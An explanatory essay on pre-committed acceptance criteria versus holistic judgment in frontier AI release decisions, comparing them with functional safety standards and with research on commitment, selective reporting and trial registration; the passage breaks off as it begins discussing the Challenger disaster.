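# Pre-committed acceptance criteria and holistic judgment in frontier AI release decisions

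## What is decided at release, and what can be fixed in advance?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write text and code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with software tools. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a frontier system as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the frontier moves as models improve. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the abilities that make the models useful can also do harm. For example, a model that helps chemists find a new medicine might help a terrorist find a new toxin.

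Before making a model available, a developer has to decide whether the risks are acceptable. This release decision applies to public launches, but also to giving access to selected customers or the developer's own staff. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the most advanced systems are often used inside the company first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make those internal decisions.

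A developer that pre-commits writes down acceptance criteria, the conditions that must hold for a risk to count as acceptable, and binds itself to them and to their consequences before it sees any results. A developer can instead use holistic judgment, which means waiting for the test results, expert opinions and other evidence and weighing them together, with no rule that settles the outcome. Since late 2023 developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks, and nearly all of them combine both approaches. Twelve companies had such a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

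### From threat to approval

The usual chain starts with a threat model, an account of how a model could contribute to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice among the industry association's member developers, describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how AI might help cause it, or they can start with what a model can do and ask where that might lead. Good threat modelling combines the two and produces a scenario that specifies the attacker's tasks, the model abilities that would help with them, and the other tools the attacker would need.

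The developer derives a capability threshold from the scenario, which is the level of dangerous ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. Holden Karnofsky's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field.

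Nobody can directly test whether a model would help people make a biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give the model to one group, withhold it from a control group, and see who succeeded. Developers instead use indicator tests and treat the scores as signs that a threshold is near. The test closest to the ideal experiment is a laboratory study with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. In a cheaper test, a human expert plays the part of the model and advises novices over a chat channel, and the researchers then turn the points where the novices got stuck into questions for a real model. Plain question sets in biology and chemistry are the cheapest tests, and were the most common kind when Karnofsky wrote. A model that does badly on easy tests, such as textbook questions, would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but so might a model that does well.

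Someone has to interpret the scores, because a low score may reflect weak elicitation (the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability) and a high one may reflect memorised answers. Karnofsky proposes handling some of this uncertainty with a buffer, so that stronger safeguards apply when tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold. In practice, the finding is often inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers who in 2025 could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold and applied the heightened safeguards as a precaution.

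Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users ask, and removing hazardous knowledge from the model. The developer must also protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. "Red teams" of testers then try to break these protections. The danger that remains is the residual risk, and it needs its own threshold. The Frontier Model Forum therefore separates the "enabling capability" threshold, which triggers the safeguards, from a later threshold for acceptable deployment, which the model must meet with its safeguards in place.

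The developer may set out its reasoning at this point as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim might be that the model will not help a novice build a biological weapon while customers reach it only through the company's servers. Narrower claims support the top one, perhaps that filters stop nearly all dangerous requests and that thieves could not steal the weights, and tests support each narrower claim. A critic can then challenge a particular step, but cannot easily spot a hazard that nobody thought to include. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases may create a false sense of safety where risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model.

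The last step is approval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, gave Meta's 75 percent for its go/no-go procedure. Under that procedure, reviewers study the residual risk, then a leadership team asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release. The graders still wanted more detail on who makes the decision and when. Bengio and colleagues observe that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's acceptance of risk before the model is released.

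Frameworks connect the early links of this chain to the later ones through if-then commitments, which Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or even further development until they are. People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little more than testing until they do. The format suits sudden, preventable catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents, for which the primer suggests monitoring and response instead.

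### Why the thresholds describe capabilities

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In United States aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, regardless of how likely anyone is to use it that way.

A simplified sum shows the distance between the two. Suppose people attempt a certain kind of attack N times a year, that an attempt succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, and that each success does harm H. If the model does not change how many people try, the harm it adds in an average year is

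N × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

If the model raises an attack's chance of success from 1 to 6 percent, the added risk depends on how often people attempt the attack. With two attempts a year, the model adds on average one successful attack every ten years, and with one attempt every fifty years, it adds one every thousand years. The added risk differs a hundredfold even though the model's capability is the same.

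Testing a model provides evidence about p₁ but not about N. Developers are badly placed to estimate N because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors, while companies know what their models can do. Developers also have few past incidents from which to estimate any of these quantities. These gaps are the main reason they use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls these thresholds a compromise, since they are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to it than training compute, which is a rough filter at best.

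Under this compromise, thresholds that ignore likelihood can be stricter than the danger warrants, and thresholds in two fields, such as persuasion and cyberattack, can unintentionally sit at quite different levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies still state risk thresholds, use them to set the capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide. However, Bengio and colleagues report that companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold.

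### Five things to fix or leave open

"Pre-committed" and "holistic" sound like two kinds of framework. They are better understood as the ends of a scale, and there are five such scales, because a developer can separately fix or leave open what it measures, how it runs the test, where the pass line lies, what follows from a fail, and who may change the rules. ("Pass" here means that the result counts as safe. On a test of dangerous ability, a high score is a fail.)

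A developer can name its tests before it trains the model, or promise only to assess biological risk by suitable means. METR singles out xAI and Magic for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks, whereas Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility.

Specifying a test in advance still leaves much undecided, because the same model can score very differently depending on the prompts, the tools it may use, any extra training beforehand and the number of attempts. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, seven include a commitment on elicitation and nine address when or how often to test.

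The UK government's test for a threshold, cited in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), is that any two people who see the same evidence should agree on whether a model has met it. A number on a named test meets this standard, but a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance" does not, because reasonable people will read it differently. Some developers judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already impose. A threshold based on marginal risk shifts whenever a competitor releases a model, even if its wording stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this could lead to "risk creep", but also that a baseline frozen at a past date could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

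Failing a criterion can lead to anything from a ban on release to further discussion. Nine of the twelve policies METR reviewed contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds that determine a decision from thresholds that inform it. Crossing a threshold that only informs might oblige the company to notify its board or run deeper tests. The company then weighs the result with everything else, including whether a rival is about to launch a similar model. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds only to inform decisions, because risk estimates are still so unreliable.

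Finally, the rules can change. All twelve policies provide for updates, which are necessary in a field this young. The important differences are who approves a change, how much notice they give, and whether the new rule can apply to a model whose results are already known. A developer can also specify in advance when it may abandon its commitments. The Carnegie Endowment primer discusses "escape clauses", which let a company do so if a competitor that does not observe the same commitments is close to building a more capable model.

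If a framework is strict on four of these and loose on the fifth, the decision depends on the fifth. An exact score limit settles little if executives can decide freely what to do after a fail. An absolute ban on releasing models that give "meaningful" help to weapon-makers leaves open what counts as "meaningful". Similarly, a developer can commit to writing a safety case without committing to any standard for a good one.

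### One test under two rules

A hypothetical developer has a biology test of 100 troubleshooting questions, based on problems novices run into in the laboratory. Human experts average 62 correct answers, and the new model gets 53. The table gives two sets of rules the company might have in place when it receives that score.

| | Fully fixed | Fully open |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | These 100 questions, chosen before training | Whatever seems informative |
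| How it runs the test | One run, with set prompts and tools | As the testing team sees fit |
| Pass line | Fewer than 50 correct | None |
| What follows from a fail | No release until biology filters are in place and a red team has failed to break them | A panel of executives decides |
| Who may change the rules | An outside board, and only for later models | The same panel, at any time |

Under the fixed rule the model has failed, so nobody needs to argue about whether 53 is dangerous. The filters and the red team delay the launch by six weeks.

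Now the staff discover that 11 of the questions had been on a public website, and that the model answered 10 of those correctly. It answered 43 of the other 89 correctly, or 48 percent, which would have been a pass. The fixed rule doesn't cover leaked questions, so the fail stands. The result also depends on chance. If the model's true rate is 53 percent, it would still score under the line on about one in four fresh sets of 100 equally hard questions. The rule therefore has to limit the number of runs, because a developer who could try three fresh sets and keep the lowest score would have a better than even chance of a pass.

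Under the open rule, the panel hears all of this. It also hears from two biologists who found the model's answers too vague for a novice to use, and learns that a competitor's model, on sale since spring, scores 58. The marketing department has booked the launch for Tuesday. The panel approves the release with some extra monitoring. Each of its reasons may be sound, but an outsider cannot tell whether the panel would have found equally good reasons to approve a model that scored 63.

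If the score had been 41, the fixed rule would have been the more permissive of the two. Suppose that in the last week of testing someone connects the model to laboratory planning software and finds that it now repairs procedures it could not repair when it was only answering questions. Under the fixed rule, the developer may still release the model without biology filters despite this discovery, but the open panel can hold the model back.

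The developer could also fix the test, the run and the pass mark in advance, publish the score, and let the panel decide only what follows from the result. It could still launch with a score of 53, citing the leaked questions, but it would have to explain why it launched despite a published fail.

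## How does functional safety set its pass criteria?

A developer that fixes its test and pass mark in advance follows the practice of engineers who build reactor shutdown systems, train brakes and flight controls. Their discipline, functional safety, deals with protective systems that must work when something else goes wrong. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. The standard covers all industries, and committees in several industries have written their own versions.

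Engineers apply functional safety to one safety function at a time. In a chemical plant, one such function might use a sensor to detect that a reactor is overheating and a controller to open a valve before the vessel bursts.

### From hazard to pass criterion

The engineers first list the ways the plant could hurt people, and estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be. They then decide how much of that risk is tolerable. Suppose the reactor overheats dangerously once every ten years, and the company and its regulator would tolerate a burst once in 20,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in every 2,000 overheatings. If a mechanical relief valve already handles nine in ten of them, the electronic system has to handle only one a century, and may fail at most once in every 200.

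The safety requirements state what the function must do, such as opening the valve within two seconds once the temperature passes 180°C, and how dependably. IEC 61508 grades dependability in four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. The electronic system in the example needs SIL 2 with the relief valve in place and SIL 3 without it. Functions that run continuously, such as steering an aircraft, have a failure limit per hour of operation instead of per demand.

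| Level | Must fail on fewer than | Or, if it runs continuously, less than once in | Least independent assessor normally allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 100,000 hours | A person outside the work |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 1 million hours | An outside person or a separate department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 10 million hours | A separate department or organisation |
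| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 100 million hours | A separate organisation |

The standard also bars engineers from claiming that a single complex system will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 demands or once in a billion hours.

The engineers plan the final tests before they design the system. The first edition of the standard (IEC, 1998) used this order, and so does the draft third edition of the software part, which IEC (2025) circulated for a vote. For software, the plan must contain pass/fail criteria: the input signals, the expected outputs, and tolerances for things like timing. In the reactor example, testers would feed the controller a simulated rise in temperature and time the signal to the valve. If the signal took 2.3 seconds, the system would fail the test. The team would then have to record its analysis and whether it decided to continue testing or to issue a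 change request and return to an earlier stage.

An assessor then examines the whole chain. The table's last column comes from The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry group's guide for assessors and developers. Where the table gives two options, a novel or complex design calls for the more independent one. A "separate organisation" can belong to the same company if it has its own management and resources.

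To change anything after approval, the engineers analyse what the change could affect, return to the earliest affected stage and repeat the work from there. Relaxing the two-second limit would therefore take them back to the hazard analysis that produced it.

### Why the strictest levels rest on process evidence

A numerical target is only useful as a pass criterion if someone can check it. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate λ would complete it only 5 percent of the time:

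e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ.

For SIL 1 this comes to 300,000 hours, or 34 years for one unit. For SIL 4, where the rate must be below 1 in 100 million hours, it comes to 300 million hours, or roughly 34,000 years. A manufacturer running 10,000 identical units at once could finish in three and a half years if none failed. One failure would raise the requirement to about 470 million hours.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figures and warn that they hold only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. Some software, for example, stops doing its safety job when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. That combination may never have occurred in 100 million hours of operation without failure. If it occurs occasionally in the new plant, the software will occasionally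 fail there.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would be expected after 114 years. As an alternative, they considered predicting a program's final reliability from the rate at which debugging improves it. They fitted such a model to data from a real program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

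The remaining option was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use a vote among their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will almost never fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that experiments could not establish independence at the strictest levels, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

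Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. Someone who expects a million hours without failure after that test must have more or less expected them before it.

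That prior belief would usually come from the quality of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini show that this is weaker evidence than one might hope. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh system will miss its target.

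The standards rely on process evidence anyway, at least for software. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, distinguishes between random hardware failures, caused by wear and tear, and systematic faults, caused by mistakes in specification and design. Manufacturers can measure how fast a relay wears out, but software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. IEC concedes that nobody can generally put a probability on systematic failures, but lets a company claim the numerical target if it has met all the standard's requirements. For software, these are mostly development methods, such as coding rules, reviews and types of test. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that no clause requires the company to demonstrate the software's failure rate, and they know of very few cases where anyone has.

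Aircraft software follows the same logic under DO-178C, a standard by the aviation bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. Engineers assign each program a level from A to E according to what its failure could do to the aircraft. Level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, has 71 objectives, and people other than the developers must check 30 of them. When a decision in the code depends on several conditions, such as "the wheels are down and the speed is below the limit", one objective requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. This criterion is strict, but it measures how thorough the tests were, and no one can convert it into failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini complained that, under an earlier version, regulators demanded a very low failure probability and, since nobody could prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification".

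Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject some twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found little hard evidence that the recommended practices work as well as the standards assume. They called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following its methods entitles them to claim.

Civil aviation's safety record suggests that good process matters a lot. But at the strictest levels, the fixed criteria cover the work engineers have done, and the link between that work and a failure rate is a convention. A frontier developer that commits to certain tests and safeguards, without a figure for the remaining risk, is in a similar position.

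Some regulators avoid the problem by relying less on software. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

### Cars that are unsafe without a fault

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. Steering that locks at motorway speed gets the worst rating on all three scales, which puts it in the strictest of four levels, ASIL D. A rating one step milder on any one scale would put it in ASIL C. As in IEC 61508, the level sets a numerical target for hardware failures, under 1 in 100 million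 hours for ASIL D, and a set of methods for software.

This approach assumes that danger comes from a malfunction. But an automatic braking system can slam on the brakes because its radar mistakes a metal bridge for an obstacle, even though every component works as specified. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. Of these standards, it is the most relevant to AI, because a learned system can be dangerous without malfunctioning. The standard distinguishes an acceptance criterion, which limits the harm, from a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to show that the system meets the criterion.

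A manufacturer might accept one injury from needless braking per 100 million kilometres. If traffic data show that one needless stop in 50 injures someone, usually because another car was following too closely, the manufacturer can allow one needless stop per 2 million kilometres. The validation target, three over λ, is then 6 million kilometres of representative driving without a needless stop. A test fleet can drive that far, but without the traffic data the manufacturer would have to aim for 300 million kilometres without an injury.

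ISO 21448 also covers hazards that nobody has thought of. Its users sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They fix or restrict the system for the known hazardous scenarios, and drive in varied conditions to look for unknown ones. They do not have to find every hazardous scenario, but they must argue that the ones they have missed are rare enough.

### Where judgment remains

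Engineers cannot calculate how much risk is tolerable. Ziosi and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, an English court set the usual test, under which a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Competent engineers can disagree about what counts as grossly disproportionate. ALARP also requires an operator that meets the numerical limit to reduce the risk further if it can do so cheaply.

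The methods also leave room for discretion. The 61508 Association's guide lets developers replace a recommended technique with another that meets the spirit of the standard, and the assessor decides whether the substitute is good enough. A company may use an assessor who is less independent than the table prescribes if it explains why. The guide also reproduces an informal scale of rigour from IEC 61508, on which the lowest grade has limited objective acceptance criteria or none, and includes testing "based on judgement". That grade is sufficient for SIL 1 and SIL 2. SIL 3 requires objective criteria "where available".

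At the end, the assessor weighs the evidence without a formula and recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. This is holistic judgment, but with constraints that the open panel in the earlier example did not have. The engineers chose the tolerable risk before they had a result to defend. They must record every deviation and the reason for it, and someone who did not build the system decides whether to accept those reasons.

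### Would the same conditions hold for a general-purpose model?

Criteria set in advance work in these industries because engineers know most of the hazards, the specification is stable, failure data exist, and someone outside the project checks the result. General-purpose models meet these conditions unevenly.

**Known hazards.** A reactor can hurt people in a limited number of ways, and its engineers can learn from decades of accidents. Developers of AI models have worked out threat models for a few catastrophes, notably biological weapons and cyberattacks. Beyond those, Ziosi and colleagues judge that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. ISO 21448 shows that criteria can be set in advance even when the list of hazards is incomplete. But its method depends on representative driving, and no one knows what a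 representative sample of a new model's future uses would look like.

Functional safety sets its pass criteria against a stable specification. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions" and concludes that a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. An example of an explicit claim is "The valve opens within two seconds above 180°C". AI developers do specify how a model should behave, but in ordinary language, which cannot settle the right answer to every request. The product also changes after release, as customers retrain it or connect it to new tools.

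Under a functional safety rule described by Ladkin and Littlewood, a whole program takes on the integrity level of its safety-related part if that part cannot be separated from the rest. A neural network has no separable part that handles biology, so the rule would apply to the entire model. Retraining can also change behaviour anywhere in the network, so developers cannot easily reuse old evidence by arguing that only one part has changed. A filter that runs outside the model is easier to treat as a component with its own specification.

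**Failure data.** Catastrophes caused by AI models are too rare to yield a rate, but safeguards fail often enough to measure. A filter on dangerous requests resembles a safety function that acts on demand, and the same arithmetic applies. If the filter stops 3,000 attempts to get past it and misses none, its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, provided the attempts are a random sample of those it will face. Attackers break that condition because they search for the rare input that works. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis, but leaves the defences against them to other standards.

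A developer can easily run a million prompts through a model, but a person or another model then has to decide which answers were dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in 2011. Faster computers had made very long software tests feasible, so the main doubt had shifted from the number of tests to the reliability of the test equipment and of whatever judges the answers.

An outside assessor is the condition developers could most easily meet. Some laws now place duties on developers, but no body certifies frontier models before release the way aviation authorities certify aircraft. A company could still leave the verdict to a department with its own management and budget, as IEC 61508 allows at SIL 3. The assessor's job would be harder than in a chemical plant, where the evidence can be compared with an agreed list of methods for each SIL. AI has no such list, so independent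 assessors might reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

Researchers who have tried to apply acceptance criteria to frontier AI run into the same gaps. Ziosi and colleagues list defining criteria that are "meaningfully tied to harms" as an open problem, and classify it as a mismatch with established risk management rather than a failure to apply it. They argue that developers struggle to justify how strong a safeguard needs to be because capability thresholds leave out likelihood. In the reactor example, the tolerable risk and the frequency of overheating determined how strong the protection had to be. Ziosi and colleagues point to attempts to restore this link between risk and safeguard strength with explicit risk scenarios and quantitative risk tiers. Some of these attempts adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation.

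Ziosi and colleagues also question when objectives can be set. Risk management standards ask organisations to set them early and keep revising them, but it is unclear when a frontier AI developer knows enough to set them at all. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers make a similar comparison when they judge marginal risk, but they have no common baseline, and some compare a new model with human performance or with their own previous model. Cost-benefit analysis does not resolve the difficulty either, because it handles deep uncertainty poorly, as it does harms that nobody can price. Some methods are designed for deep uncertainty. Climate planners, for instance, test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues consider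 such methods largely untested for decisions about frontier AI.

Functional safety's procedures are easier to adopt than its numbers. A developer does not need a failure rate to write down the expected results before a test, record each deviation with its reason, or trace a change in a pass mark back to the threat model behind it. But Littlewood and Strigini warned against schemes that reward compliance and give companies little incentive to learn whether the practices work, and their criticism would apply here too. A developer that adopted the procedures would also have to keep checking its earlier verdicts against how its models later behaved.

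## Why fix the criteria before seeing the results?

The engineers in the reactor example settled the tolerable risk before they had a system to approve. AI developers have practical reasons to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum argues that safeguards against biological and cyber attacks can take a lot of time and money to build, so a developer that sets its thresholds early can start building them before it needs them. Thresholds also give staff and outsiders a standard to hold the company to. The Forum warns that without thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc, which makes it harder to weigh risks against benefits.

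These are reasons for planning ahead, but a company could accept all of them and still feel free to change the plan on launch day. The case for a binding commitment is that later judgment can go wrong even when the people making it are competent and honest. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have studied three ways this can happen.

### When a good rule becomes expensive

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott showed that a government that always does what is best at the time can get worse results than one that commits to a rule in advance. In one of their examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but people build there because they know the government will protect the houses with dams once they exist.

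Suppose the houses are worth $60 million to their owners, a flood would do $150 million of damage, and the dams cost $100 million. Once the houses are there, building the dams is the right decision, because they prevent more damage than they cost. But society ends up $40 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government had been unable to build dams, nobody would have risked a $150 million loss for a $60 million gain.

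In the mathematical version there are two periods. Society's welfare S depends on the government's policies, π₁ and π₂, and on people's choices, x₁ and x₂. A government that reaches the second period treats x₁ as settled and picks π₂ for its effects from then on. But people chose x₁ partly by guessing what π₂ would be, so the best plan also has to count

∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁).

This term is the value of the later policy's influence on earlier behaviour. A policymaker deciding in the second period has no reason to include it, because the first period is over. Unless the term is zero, the decision that looks best at the time differs from the one the best plan calls for. Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem arises even if the policymaker understands the economy perfectly and cares about the whole future.

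Most people already accept this reasoning about patents. Once someone has invented a drug, society would gain by letting every manufacturer copy it. Few people would cancel patents for that reason, because inventors would anticipate it and have less reason to develop new drugs.

A release decision can have the same structure. Suppose a developer announces in January that if a model fails its biology test, it will not launch the model until filters are in place. Building the filters in advance would cost $10 million. By June the model has failed, there are no filters, and a rival is about to launch. A three-month delay would cost $300 million in sales. The executives put the expected harm of launching without filters at $200 million, and they count harm to strangers as heavily as their own losses. On those figures they should launch. The engineers foresaw this in January, so they worked on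 something else. If they had believed the rule, they would have built the filters, and the company would have prevented $200 million of expected harm for $10 million.

Kydland and Prescott's argument gives a reason to have a rule only if somebody relies on it in advance. Here, the developer's own engineers do. It could also be a rival that holds back because it trusts the developer to do the same, or a government that sees less need to regulate.

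They also assume that the policymaker's goals stay the same, but a company's goals may change when a launch is at stake. Executives who wrote the rule before the model was built may value caution less once investors are waiting and the value of their own shares depends on the outcome. This more familiar kind of temptation strengthens the case for binding the decision.

A written rule binds no one unless it is hard to change. Kydland and Prescott trace the problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers consider how their choices affected earlier decisions. A law against building on the flood plain would do this, at least while it is hard to repeal, but a threshold that executives can rewrite in an afternoon would not. A binding rule can still respond to events. The policies in Kydland and Prescott's model may depend on anything the policymaker can observe, so a developer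 could commit to one response if a rival has launched and another if it has not, as long as it writes both down beforehand.

### Choosing the test afterwards

A developer can honour its promise about what follows a fail and still avoid the fail by choosing which test counts. Suppose there are five defensible tests for a dangerous ability, and a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing each of them, independently of the others. If the developer names one test in advance, a dangerous model gets through 20 percent of the time. If it runs all five and then decides which was the most suitable, it can find a pass with probability

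1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

Choosing the test after seeing the results also makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a safe model passes each test 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one 20 percent of the time, the tests are independent, and an observer starts out thinking that the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the developer named the test in advance, a pass should make the observer 82 percent confident that the model is safe. If the developer ran five tests and picked one that the model passed, the published result would look the same, but the observer should be only 60 percent confident, because nearly every safe model and about two-thirds of dangerous models would pass at least one of the five.

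Real tests overlap, which reduces the effect. If all five always agreed, choosing among them would gain the developer nothing. But a developer also chooses the prompts, the number of attempts, the questions to discard and the human experts to compare the model with, and each choice gives the developer another chance to get a pass.

Psychologists have measured the effect of this kind of freedom in their own field. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) generated 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect in them and counted how often a researcher with some ordinary freedoms could still get a significant result.

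| What the researcher may decide after seeing the data | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten more people to each group | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three groups to compare | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

The two outcomes in the second row overlapped a good deal, with a correlation of 0.5, and the error rate still nearly doubled.

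To show that this can happen with real people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then asked for their dates of birth. After the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference.

Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right analysis, combined with the wish for a particular result, rather than dishonesty. In about 30 articles they looked through, researchers who discarded reaction times as "too fast" set the cutoff anywhere from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Any of these cutoffs is defensible, so a researcher can sincerely choose the one that gives the result they want. An AI developer usually hopes to find no sign of danger, and that result is even easier to reach because almost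 any weakness in the elicitation helps produce it.

Simmons and colleagues mainly recommend disclosure. Researchers should decide in advance when to stop collecting data, but may otherwise analyse it as they see fit, as long as they list everything they measured and also report the results without their exclusions and adjustments. This would work well in the example of the five tests, because a reader who saw one pass and four fails would know that a dangerous model was about 900 times more likely than a safe one to produce them. Disclosure could therefore do much of what pre-commitment does, provided readers can be sure they have seen all the results. Simmons and colleagues concede that their remedy would not stop deliberate deception.

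Medicine went further and set up a public register. Researchers who enter a trial in the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, must name its primary outcome, the one by which others should judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication.

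Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since about six in ten used a placebo in both periods. Industry support should have pushed the results the other way, because companies had contributed funds or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. A shortage of effective new heart drugs is also an unlikely explanation, because regulators had already approved the treatments in these trials. Kaplan and Irvin found it harder to dismiss improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the trials, and may have picked questions whose answers were more uncertain. They conclude that their study cannot show that registration caused the fall.

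Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked only that researchers had registered their trials before publication, so some may have named their primary outcome when the trial was well under way. The 8 percent is also low for large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), 33 of the 120 very large trials (28 percent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

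Stronger evidence comes from within the later group, because it does not depend on comparing two periods in which so much else changed. In 12 of those 25 trials, Kaplan and Irvin found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose which outcome to report, they might have reported success about as often as their predecessors.

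### How the acceptable level drifts

A developer with fixed tests still has to decide, for each model, how bad a result it will accept. The best-known study of how such a limit can move is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, and hot gas burned through.

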